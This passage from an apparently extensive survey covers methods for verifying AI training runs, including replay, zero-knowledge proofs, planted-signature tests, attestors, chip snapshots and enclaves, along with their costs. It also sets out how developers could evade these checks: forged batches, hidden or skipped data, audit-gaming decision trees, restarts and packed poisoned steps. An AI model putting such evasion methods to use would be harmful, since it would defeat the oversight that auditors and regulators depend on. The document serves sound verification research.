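| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times | At closest, the same size or 10 times |

The error from replacing a single example depends on how well the model has already learned it. Late in training, most examples have a small loss and a small gradient, so the forger can easily find a substitute. Early in training, gradients are large and good substitutes are rare. A record appears in one batch of every epoch, so the forger has to replace it early in training as well as late.

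Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect current forging attacks. This corrects the earlier work, which never compared its errors with hardware noise. But the conclusion depends on the verifier knowing how much error to tolerate. A digit classifier replayed on an RTX 4090 with an error of about 10⁻⁸. An honest log made on a Tesla V100 can show an error as large as 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who set the tolerance from the RTX 4090 alone would reject it. Loosening the tolerance to avoid this makes forgeries harder to detect, especially with bfloat16.

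Baluta and colleagues, whose earlier analysis Suliman and colleagues extend, would accept no error. They argue that the same seeds, software and hardware always give the same numbers, so any difference is a sign of cheating. The Dublin measurements support this for a single type of chip in deterministic mode, where the error was exactly zero, but there was some error between the two chips. Applying the zero-error rule across chips would require software that gives identical results on different chips, such as RepOps.

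A verifier who replays only some of the training steps can also miss the forged ones. In the MNIST experiments of Kong and colleagues, a run had 12,000 steps and each record appeared in 20 of them. If a forger replaces only the 20 batches that contain a particular record, a verifier who replays 29 random steps has less than a 5% chance of checking any of them. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that proving exactly which data a model used requires replaying every step.

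Exact arithmetic defeats approximate forgeries, but it would not stop a batch that gave exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that no such substitute exists when the batch has one example. With larger batches, infinitely many exist if

d · b > h · (d + b)

where d is the number of inputs, b the batch size and h the number of units in the first hidden layer. For pictures of 784 pixels, batches of 32 and 8 hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so substitutes exist. With 100 hidden units, the batch would need at least 115 pictures.

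The substitute images they constructed look noisy and have fractional pixel values, so a verifier who inspects the data would reject them. They conjecture that finding valid substitutes is computationally infeasible, but have not proved it. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data from the verifier, so it would also have to prove that every input is valid.

### Tying the order of the data to the data

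A forger needs the freedom to decide which examples go into which batch. Choi and colleagues remove it by computing the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, H is the hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks. If the owner deletes one record from the declared dataset, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the whole order of the data, so the real checkpoints no longer match them. Unlike a seed sent by the verifier, this one requires no contact before training. This method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, or other training where the data don't exist in advance.

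*zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme that proves unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, also prevents the trainer from choosing the batches by selecting them with a random function whose output anyone can verify. This safeguard doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because a batch with the copy produces nearly the same gradient regardless of order. The scheme therefore has the trainer prove how similar the updates from the remaining examples are to the update from the deleted one, and flags the closest matches as suspicious.

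### Undeclared data and missing data

A developer could also declare an honest dataset and train on something else besides, or skip part of what it declared. Choi and colleagues detect some of this without replay, using the fact that a language model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. They define memorization of an example d at weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

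Memorization, M, is the held-out loss minus the loss on an example d, so if those losses are 3.0 and 2.9, M is 0.1. For data from segment i, M should jump between the checkpoints before and after that segment, then slowly fade. The verifier computes M at those checkpoints for 1% of each segment's examples. This takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any segments the verifier replays.

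The test used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones showed no jump in the model's memory of the declared data. A forger could restore the jump by briefly training each invented checkpoint on that data, but the verifier might notice the larger weight updates. In a log joined from two runs, the model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join.

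To estimate how much declared data a developer skipped, the verifier looks at the examples with the smallest jumps. By definition, 10% of held-out examples fall into the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall there too. If 4% of a segment's declared examples fall there, the developer can't have skipped more than 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. In the experiments, this upper limit separated honest segments from ones with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing, across 20 random seeds. A high limit is a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that data was skipped.

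The memorization test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and replay confirmed the difference. A developer who leaves out as much declared text as it secretly adds would suppress this extra movement, but would then have to pass the subtraction test.

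The 5% addition to one segment is about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run. A verifier who replayed one segment at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking the altered one. Choi and colleagues therefore say their tests can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. The effect grew stronger in larger models, up to a billion weights, but weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, which makes that a convenient time to add undeclared data.

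### A customer's test with planted examples

A customer who sends data to a fine-tuning service can include examples that leave a recognizable trace in the model. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues add a random-looking trigger phrase to the end of some questions and a random-looking signature phrase to the beginning of the answers. In most of their tests, these planted examples made up 0.5% of the data. After fine-tuning, the customer asks the model roughly ten questions containing the trigger and checks whether the signature appears.

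This tests for influence, whereas replay tests the computation. It doesn't need the weights or a log, so it works through a company's programming interface. On seven datasets, the small language models Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B produced the signature in more than 60% of cases, except for Llama on summaries of Japanese news (36%). GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, produced it every time. The planted examples had little effect on ordinary performance.

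The paper gives p-values of around 10⁻⁴⁰ for a provider who guesses the signature without training. This assumes that each answer matches independently. But all the planted examples carry the same signature, so one right guess would match them all, and the real chance of passing is the chance of getting that one guess right. That chance is still small, because the customer picks a phrase that a language model is unlikely to write.

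A provider who trains on only part of the data is a bigger problem. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that if there are 50 planted examples among 10,000 and half the signatures must appear, a provider would need about half the data for an even chance of passing. They assume that the model learns the signature only for planted examples it has seen. In their tests, however, five planted examples were enough to teach the response, even in a dataset of 100,000. A random tenth of the data would include at least five of the 50 planted examples about 57% of the time, and a random fifth would do so 98% of the time. With five or more, the model would probably respond to the trigger in any question.

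Searching for repeated phrases is an even easier attack on some datasets. On the recipe and reading-comprehension datasets, the provider needed only the 0.5% of the data with the most repeated ten-word phrases, which is exactly the planted share. Asking GPT-4o to look for suspicious patterns worked much less well, finding the planted examples only when they made up a tenth of a very small dataset. The paper argues that the provider wouldn't know which phrase length to search for, but a provider can try several. The customer could make both attacks harder by planting many different trigger-signature pairs.

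Even a test that no provider could cheat would show only that the model was trained on the planted examples. Zhang, Pal and colleagues note that it can't show how many passes the provider made through the data, or whether it used full fine-tuning or the less expensive LoRA. The test also can't rule out training on extra data.

### Genuine certificates for bad models

Some cryptographic schemes certify a property of the finished model, such as accuracy or fairness, while hiding its weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the certificate can be mathematically correct and still mislead. In a typical scheme, the provider sees the auditor's test set before committing to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof then shows that the model does well on that test set.

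Their main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer builds a training set for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Include every audit example with its correct answer.
2. For each audit example, add copies with one feature shifted slightly up or down, all labelled "deny".
3. Train the tree in the ordinary way until every branch ends in examples with a single label.

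With 1,000 audit examples and 20 features, this adds 40,000 rows. The finished tree approves only claims that are nearly identical to an approved audit example. The insurer did train the tree correctly on its committed data, so a proof of training also passes. In experiments, such an attack produced more than 99% accuracy on the audit set and less than 30% on new examples from the same source. The attacks on accuracy and fairness also worked when the provider knew only a small fraction of the audit set.

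To pass a fairness audit, the provider labels the audit examples at random, so that the model treats both groups equally on them, and labels the surrounding points by group membership. The attack on differential privacy requires no knowledge of the audit. The prescribed noise hides only one example's contribution, so if the provider puts a person's record into the data 100 times, the noise is up to 100 times too weak for that person. The proof that the provider added the prescribed noise is still valid.

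Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't solve the problem. Luck and colleagues prove that a provider can pass Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples, by adding more copies of the audit examples to the training set. Of nine published schemes they reviewed, three were vulnerable, three resisted the attack, and three left out details but suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable.

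Good results on a fixed test set do not always carry over to new cases. Luck and colleagues propose a definition that a provider meets only if the claimed property holds, up to a small error, for the whole population the data come from. Their protocol makes the provider commit to the model first, then tests it on fresh data independent of the model and its training set. Liang and colleagues use the same order in their proofs of a language model's loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a model fixed in advance and tested on 3,745 fresh examples has at most a 5% chance of scoring two or more percentage points above its true accuracy.

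An auditor who reveals the test examples needs new ones for the next audit. New examples also don't expose a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

In some audits, the provider makes no commitment and only answers the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses *private information retrieval*, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. The provider has to answer a large set of questions, and the auditor secretly uses only some of the answers. If 500 of 10,000 answers count and the provider needs to falsify a fifth of those, it has to falsify about 2,000 answers instead of 100, which makes the manipulation easier to detect afterwards.

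### Seeds, discarded runs and chosen data

A proof of one training run gives no information about runs the developer discarded. Suppose a poor training method passes a test by luck with one random seed in 20. A developer who tries 20 seeds has a 64% chance that at least one passes, and can then submit a valid proof for that run. Each attempt takes a full training run, so this is most realistic for fine-tuning jobs and small experiments.

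Computing the seed from the dataset doesn't stop a developer from training with many seeds and reporting only one run. Choi and colleagues also include a number r in the computation so that honest developers can repeat experiments, which allows about 4.3 billion seeds per dataset. Removing r wouldn't help much, because changing one unimportant character in the data also gives a new seed. A verifier who issues the seeds can count them and ask about any unreported runs, but this works only if the developer can't train unregistered models elsewhere.

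Unregistered training also makes the declared data less informative. A developer could train a secret model on forbidden text, have it write millions of new documents, and declare those documents as the dataset. Every step of the declared run would pass replay or a succinct proof, and the memorization tests would find the declared text in the right segments. The dataset's hash fixes the documents but doesn't show who or what wrote them. A committed list of sources and licences, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, has the same limit, because the proof shows only that the batches follow the list. Somebody else has to check whether the list is true.

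## Is any scheme practical for a large pretraining run?

Nobody has published a certified pretraining run for a model with more than about two billion weights, so the resources needed to certify a larger one still have to be estimated. Training a model with 70 billion weights for 100,000 steps, at 150 million tokens per step, would use 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so this run would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times Shavit's estimate for GPT-3. If each H100 averages 40% of its top speed, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 45 days on a cluster of 4,096 chips, at 38 seconds per step.

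The computing costs about $8.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) assumes that price for an even larger run.

### Replaying a random sample

One checkpoint of this model, with its optimizer state, takes 840 gigabytes, and the prover has to choose how often to save one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 terabytes costs about $50,000 a year. The totals below use that rate and assume the verifier replays 29 random segments, enough for a 95% chance of catching a prover who forged a tenth of the run.

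| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Storage cost, one year | Share of the run replayed | Replay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 TB | $52,000 | 29% | $2.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 100 | 840 TB | $520,000 | 2.9% | $250,000 | $770,000 |
| 10 | 8,400 TB | $5.2 million | 0.29% | $25,000 | $5.2 million |

At these prices, the total cost is lowest with a checkpoint about every 140 steps, at about 8% of the cost of the run. A company that can pay for the training can afford this too, so replay is impractical at this size for reasons other than cost.

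The verifier's hardware is a bigger obstacle. Replaying 2.9% of the run takes about 127,000 chip-hours, or 31 hours on the developer's own 4,096 chips. A verifier could fit the model on 16 chips, which have just enough memory for the weights, the optimizer state and the gradients, but would then need about 330 days. Unless the developer trained with software that fixes the order of the additions, the verifier also needs either a cluster of the same size and layout or a looser tolerance. Published measurements of honest replay error cover only models of up to a few billion weights on a few chips, so nobody knows how loose the tolerance would have to be.

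Keeping the data and weights secret is harder still. The verifier receives the 29 segments, which contain about 435 billion tokens, more than the entire training set of Open-1B. It also receives 29 copies of the model, the latest of which will on average come from 97% of the way through the run, so the developer would be handing over a nearly finished product. If the verifier also replays the largest updates to catch a single false jump, it needs the weights from every checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, that is 280 terabytes, which takes two and a half days to send over a ten-gigabit line.

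Su and colleagues compare gradients, which needs no exact replay, but their evidence files were small because the provider trained only one layer, with 24.9 million weights. The illustrative model has 2,800 times as many. Their recommended settings also suit much longer runs. They suggest segments of 2,000 steps and checks on 5% or 10% of them, but a run of 100,000 steps has only 50 such segments. If a provider forged a tenth of that run, checking two or three segments would miss the forgery about three quarters of the time. Exact replay with a log of rounding decisions looks worse. Su and colleagues calculate that, for their small job, it would take 4.75 times as much verification work and 1,149 times as much storage, or about 53 terabytes.

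### Running it twice

In refereed delegation, the approach Verde uses, the referee doesn't need a cluster, but someone has to repeat the whole run. With the exact-sum arithmetic of Rhyner and colleagues, the two runs would cost between $19 million and $32 million, if the slowdowns they measured on up to four chips held for thousands. At the speed of the Open-1B software, the two runs would cost about $90 million. The second trainer would also need 4,096 chips and a copy of the secret data, and the organizations with that many chips to spare are often the developer's competitors.

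Exact comparison has another problem at this scale that small experiments would not reveal. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and no correct replay can match the step where this happens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so an honest run of 4.4 million chip-hours would contain roughly 44 to 440 of them.

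A verifier who replayed 2.9% of the run with a tolerance of zero would expect to encounter between 1 and 13 of these steps, and even at the lower rate would reject an honest developer about 70% of the time. In a refereed dispute, an honest trainer whose chip made an error would lose to anyone who recomputed the step correctly. A workable protocol therefore has to allow a few isolated errors. But a cheat could disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

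Projects that spread pretraining over volunteers' machines mostly use neither duplicate runs nor proofs. Instead, they admit only contributors they know, or they measure whether each submitted update lowers the model's loss on held-out text and ignore the ones that don't. A worker who took a shortcut will still pass the loss test if the update lowers the loss.

### Proving every step

The closest available measurement for estimating how long a succinct proof would take comes from VeriLoRA, which took 327 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. If proving time grows in proportion to the weights and the tokens, proving the illustrative run would take 3.6 billion chip-hours, which is about 800 times as much as the training and would occupy the 4,096-chip cluster for a century.

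This favourable reading assumes that the 327 seconds cover the whole model. If they cover only one of its 40 layers, the factor is about 33,000. VeriLoRA also proves updates only for small adapters, whereas pretraining updates all 70 billion weights at every step. However, a well-designed prover for large batches should do better than simple scaling suggests.

Provers for inference may be much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a vendor's claim, from a blog post that was not peer reviewed, of proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. If a prover could handle training at that speed, allowing three times the work per token for the backward pass, proving the illustrative run would still take about 120 times as much computing as training it.

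Proving 29 random steps would take from about a quarter to nearly ten times as much computing as the whole run, depending on how VeriLoRA's time is interpreted. The developer would also have to train in fixed-point arithmetic from the start, which nobody has shown to work for a model of this size.

It is feasible to prove the finished model's loss. Scaling up Liang and colleagues' 131 seconds for 13 billion weights gives about 12 minutes for a 512-token passage, or 16 days on one chip for a million tokens of test text. They timed their proofs on made-up numbers arranged in the shapes of real models, so a working system may be slower.

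### Proving a sample of the real arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that proving everything is hopeless, and cite an earlier estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They argue that the figure reflects the way cryptographers have built these proofs so far. Their design, published in June 2026, keeps the developer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic and proves only small random samples of it. It works roughly like this:

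1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a full specification of the training step, the initial weights and the dataset.
2. At every step, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate values per layer, and the developer publishes the results in a chain. Devices on the cluster's network cables, installed by the auditor, hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step, an operation and some random entries of its result. The developer re-runs that part of the step and proves that the entries follow from the committed inputs and match the recorded traffic.

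The network devices serve as an outside witness, because the developer makes all the other commitments. Without them, the developer could publish a consistent chain of hashes for a run that never took place.

The proof comes from a *zkVM*, a general-purpose system that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. The scheme would add special circuits that reproduce the exact rounding of a 16-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit addition, using about 90 equations for each pair. Random mixing, which makes matrix products easy to check in a finite field, doesn't work on rounded numbers because the result depends on the order of mixing, so the auditor checks 4,605 individual entries of each matrix product. If the developer had altered 1% of the entries, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁰.

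They work out the costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a $100 million budget. Few of the figures are measurements.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training that repeats exactly on the same kind of chip | 1.6% to 8.2% slower | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% slower | Projected; a partial test gave 1.6% to 3.3% |
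| Proof of one "full step" | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| All the proofs for a run | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Calculated for one possible mix of checks |
| Total burden on the developer | 2% to 10% | Projected |
| Working prototype | About 36 months away | Estimated |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require identical bits only between chips of the same model, not across makers, so the first row isn't directly comparable with Open-1B's fivefold slowdown, though it looks surprisingly good beside it. This approach also requires someone to write a new rounding circuit for every chip design. Their measurement leaves out *tensor parallelism*, which splits each layer across the chips in one machine. The settings that make tensor parallelism repeatable cut communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%, and the custom software that would avoid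 this loss doesn't exist yet.

The seven-hour estimate assumes a "full step" of only 2,048 tokens, while a step in the illustrative run has 150 million, or about 73,000 times as many. By the same accounting, checking a 70-billion-weight model on one 2,048-token batch would take roughly 3,000 chip-hours, while a single chip can train on that batch in about two seconds. The overhead stays low because the auditor checks very little of the run. The suggested mix includes ten full-step proofs, which would cover 10 of the illustrative run's 7.3 billion batches, along with thousands of narrower checks.

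This is enough to expose a developer who departs from the plan on a large scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a developer who corrupted 1% of the steps would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of escaping 1,000 random step checks. If the developer altered only one step out of 100,000, the same checks would find it 1% of the time. Tampering with one batch inside a step would be even harder to find, because the auditor could pick the right step but check the wrong batch. The researchers call the scheme "detection-grade" and don't claim certainty.

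The design is at its strongest when the question is how much computing a run used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and relies on developers to report the figure. The illustrative run, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, falls below that line, so its developer might want to prove that the run stayed there. A developer who wanted to hide extra computing would have three options, all fairly easy to expose:

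- Train a larger model than declared. The committed weights then have the wrong shape, and opening a few of them shows it.
- Train on more data than declared. If the real dataset is twice the declared size, half of all random checks on the input fail, and seven checks expose the developer 99% of the time.
- Train for more steps than declared. The network devices count more rounds of messages than the published chain has steps.

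Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such checks to cost $15,000 to $25,000 for the whole run. But the network devices sit in the declared cluster, so they would not detect a second cluster elsewhere.

Nobody has built the full system. No published proof covers the backward pass of even a million-weight language model in native floating point. The paper describes producing one as the riskiest milestone, since a basic obstacle there would force a redesign. It also lists 13 open problems, including how to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model. The design covers only pretraining inside one data centre, and only dense models, in which every weight is used to process every token. Several of the largest current models instead use a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few parts of the network, and developers now do a good deal of reinforcement learning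 after pretraining.

The 81-terabyte figure for the 405-billion-weight model assumes that the developer keeps the weights from only the latest 100 steps. After the run ended, an auditor could not check step 40,000, for example, unless the developer had saved the weights from every step or could regenerate that step exactly from an earlier checkpoint. The auditor therefore has to send its challenges during training.

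### A checker that runs beside the training

Liu and Sharma have built and released a working system, described in *Training Witnesses* (September 2026). It needs no large archive of checkpoints because it checks steps as soon as they happen, on the developer's own machines. A small program called the *attestor* runs alongside the training and records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before and after each step. After recording them, it draws a random number to decide whether to check that step. It checks about 1% of steps, repeating each from a temporary copy and comparing the results. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and the attestor signs it with a key that it uses only once.

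The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, since the attestor takes it at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random directions and hashes the much smaller product. Liu and Sharma prove that anyone who changes the weights without changing this product has to alter many of them. An attestor that compares even one randomly chosen weight during a check therefore has a good chance of noticing the change.

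In their tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The largest model had 2.02 billion weights and ran on two H100s. They also tried to defeat the fingerprint on an honestly trained model with 100 million weights, by searching for altered weights that changed the model's behaviour on chosen text but not its fingerprint. The check caught every altered model they report.

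The verifier can read the certificate as a stream on one processor core, without a cluster or the training data. The verifier can also check whether a given passage was in the training data, because the certificate contains a short hash for every window of consecutive tokens. The developer can show that passages from a test set are absent from the training data, which neither planted examples nor memorization tests can do.

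For the illustrative run, replaying 1% of the steps means 1,000 replays, so the additional training work would be small. But the certificate would take up about 120 terabytes, at eight bytes per hash for 15 trillion tokens. Large clusters also break down and restart many times during a run, but Liu and Sharma's security argument gives each run one registered attempt and treats an aborted one as a failure. Otherwise, a cheat could restart until the random checks missed the false steps. A version for thousands of chips would need a rule that allows honest restarts but prevents this kind of cheating.

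Their sampling has the usual weakness that an attacker can pack the tampered examples into a few steps. They tested it with the examples spread evenly over the run, and it caught nearly all of them at rates high enough to poison a model. If only 100 steps are false, checking 1% of steps misses all of them 37% of the time, and with 10 false steps, 90% of the time. One of the studies they cite found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples however large the training set is, so on a big run an attacker could fit them into a small share of the steps.

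Everything else depends on the attestor, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma therefore disguise its code and assume that the developer can't change it, copy its secrets or imitate it, which is an engineering assumption rather than a mathematical one. The disguise draws on *white-box cryptography*, which tries to hide keys in software that an opponent can inspect freely. Cryptanalysts broke the best-known early design in 2004. A researcher who wants a place on a leaderboard may not bother to take the attestor apart, but a state or large company that could gain a billion dollars by cheating probably would. Liu and Sharma note that a zkVM could replace the disguised program. Their proofs assume a zkVM, but they measured the disguised program, which is faster.

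### Snapshots taken by the chips

All these schemes start with a developer who declares a run and agrees to have it checked. Shavit's 2023 plan is also meant to find runs that nobody declared, so it begins with the chips:

1. Firmware in each data-centre chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can recover later.
2. Developers keep a training transcript for every large run. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer has to show which run it came from, and the inspector re-runs parts of that transcript.
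3. Governments track the chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large unregistered stock.

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has a million chips and somebody secretly uses 4,096 of them for a run like the illustrative one. If each of those chips takes at least one snapshot during the run, inspecting 730 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding one that took part. The owner would then have to explain a set of weights that matches no declared transcript.

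The plan shifts trust to chip makers and customs records. It fails if owners can alter the firmware, and Shavit acknowledges that older chips lack the necessary security features. It also has the same problems as replay. Shavit presents it as a high-level design and built none of it. Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools in their catalogue of open problems as "hypothetical and speculative".

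### Trusting the hardware

Attestation usually relies on an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The enclave signs its statements with a key that the manufacturer built in.

Laminator, a research system from 2024, uses an enclave to sign statements about a model, such as that it was trained on a particular dataset or reached a certain accuracy. To cover a large run this way, all of the training must happen inside enclaves. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a protected mode that allows this. It slows a job on one chip only a little, because the data stay in that chip's own memory. The mode suits pretraining less well, because thousands of chips exchange gradients at every step and must encrypt that traffic.

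The scheme in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) runs training on ordinary chips and has an enclave check a random share of the work. Checking 15% of the work made training take 30.2% longer for RoBERTa-large, a language model with a few hundred million weights. As models get larger, training starts having to wait for the enclave at lower check rates, so a big run would need many more enclaves or far fewer checks.

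In 2025, several research teams defeated enclaves on current server processors by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. Some extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker produce valid attestations for code that never ran. The attacks require physical access to the machine, which manufacturers usually exclude from their guarantees. That exclusion may be acceptable to someone renting a server from a cloud company, but in a proof of training, the prover is the party that might cheat and normally owns the machines.

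Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that rival states in a treaty are unlikely to trust the designs, which belong to a handful of companies. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Their own scheme would still benefit from better enclaves, since its network devices can't see traffic between chips inside one machine. They say Nvidia's current protected mode has neither the interface nor the speed to hash that traffic.

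### The schemes compared

The overheads in the table come from experiments with different baselines, and those marked "projected" or "scaled" were not measured at full size.

| Scheme | What the verifier has to trust | Overhead | Largest model demonstrated | Known attack or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the largest updates, Jia and colleagues | A tight tolerance | 3% to 26% of the run replayed, for checkpoints every 12 to 100 steps | 23.7 million weights | Tiny learning rates, doctored data, blindfold top-Q |
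| Commitments and random replay, Nguyen and colleagues | A draw the prover can't predict | 2.9% of the illustrative run, plus 840 TB (scaled) | About 500,000 weights | Tampering with a few steps |
| Gradient comparison, Su and colleagues | An honest majority on the committee | 14% | 4 billion weights, 24.9 million of them trained | Attacks on the optimizer state not covered |
| Refereed delegation, Arun and colleagues | At least one honest trainer | A second full run, each 1.1 to 5.2 times slower | 8 billion weights for short runs, 1.61 billion for a full pretraining run (reproducible software only) | Collusion; silent chip errors |
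| Succinct proof of every step | Cryptography and correct code | At least 800 times the training (scaled) | About 10 million weights in full, 13 billion with adapters only | Genuine steps added to a stolen model; code that doesn't bind the weights |
| Proof of the final loss, Liang and colleagues | Cryptography and fresh test text | About 2 minutes per 512 tokens | 13 billion weights, with synthetic numbers | A stolen copy passes |
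| Sampled proofs and network devices, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Cryptography and the network devices | 2% to 10% (projected) | None; 7 billion weights for repeatable training | Tampering with a few steps; traffic inside one machine |
| Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | A disguised program on the developer's machine | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | 2.02 billion weights on two chips | Taking the program apart; tampering with a few steps |
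| Chip snapshots, Shavit | Chip firmware and supply records | Not measured | None | Older or unregistered chips |
| Enclave checks, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | The chip maker, and nobody tampering with the machine | 30% at a 15% check rate | A few hundred million weights | Physical attacks on enclaves |
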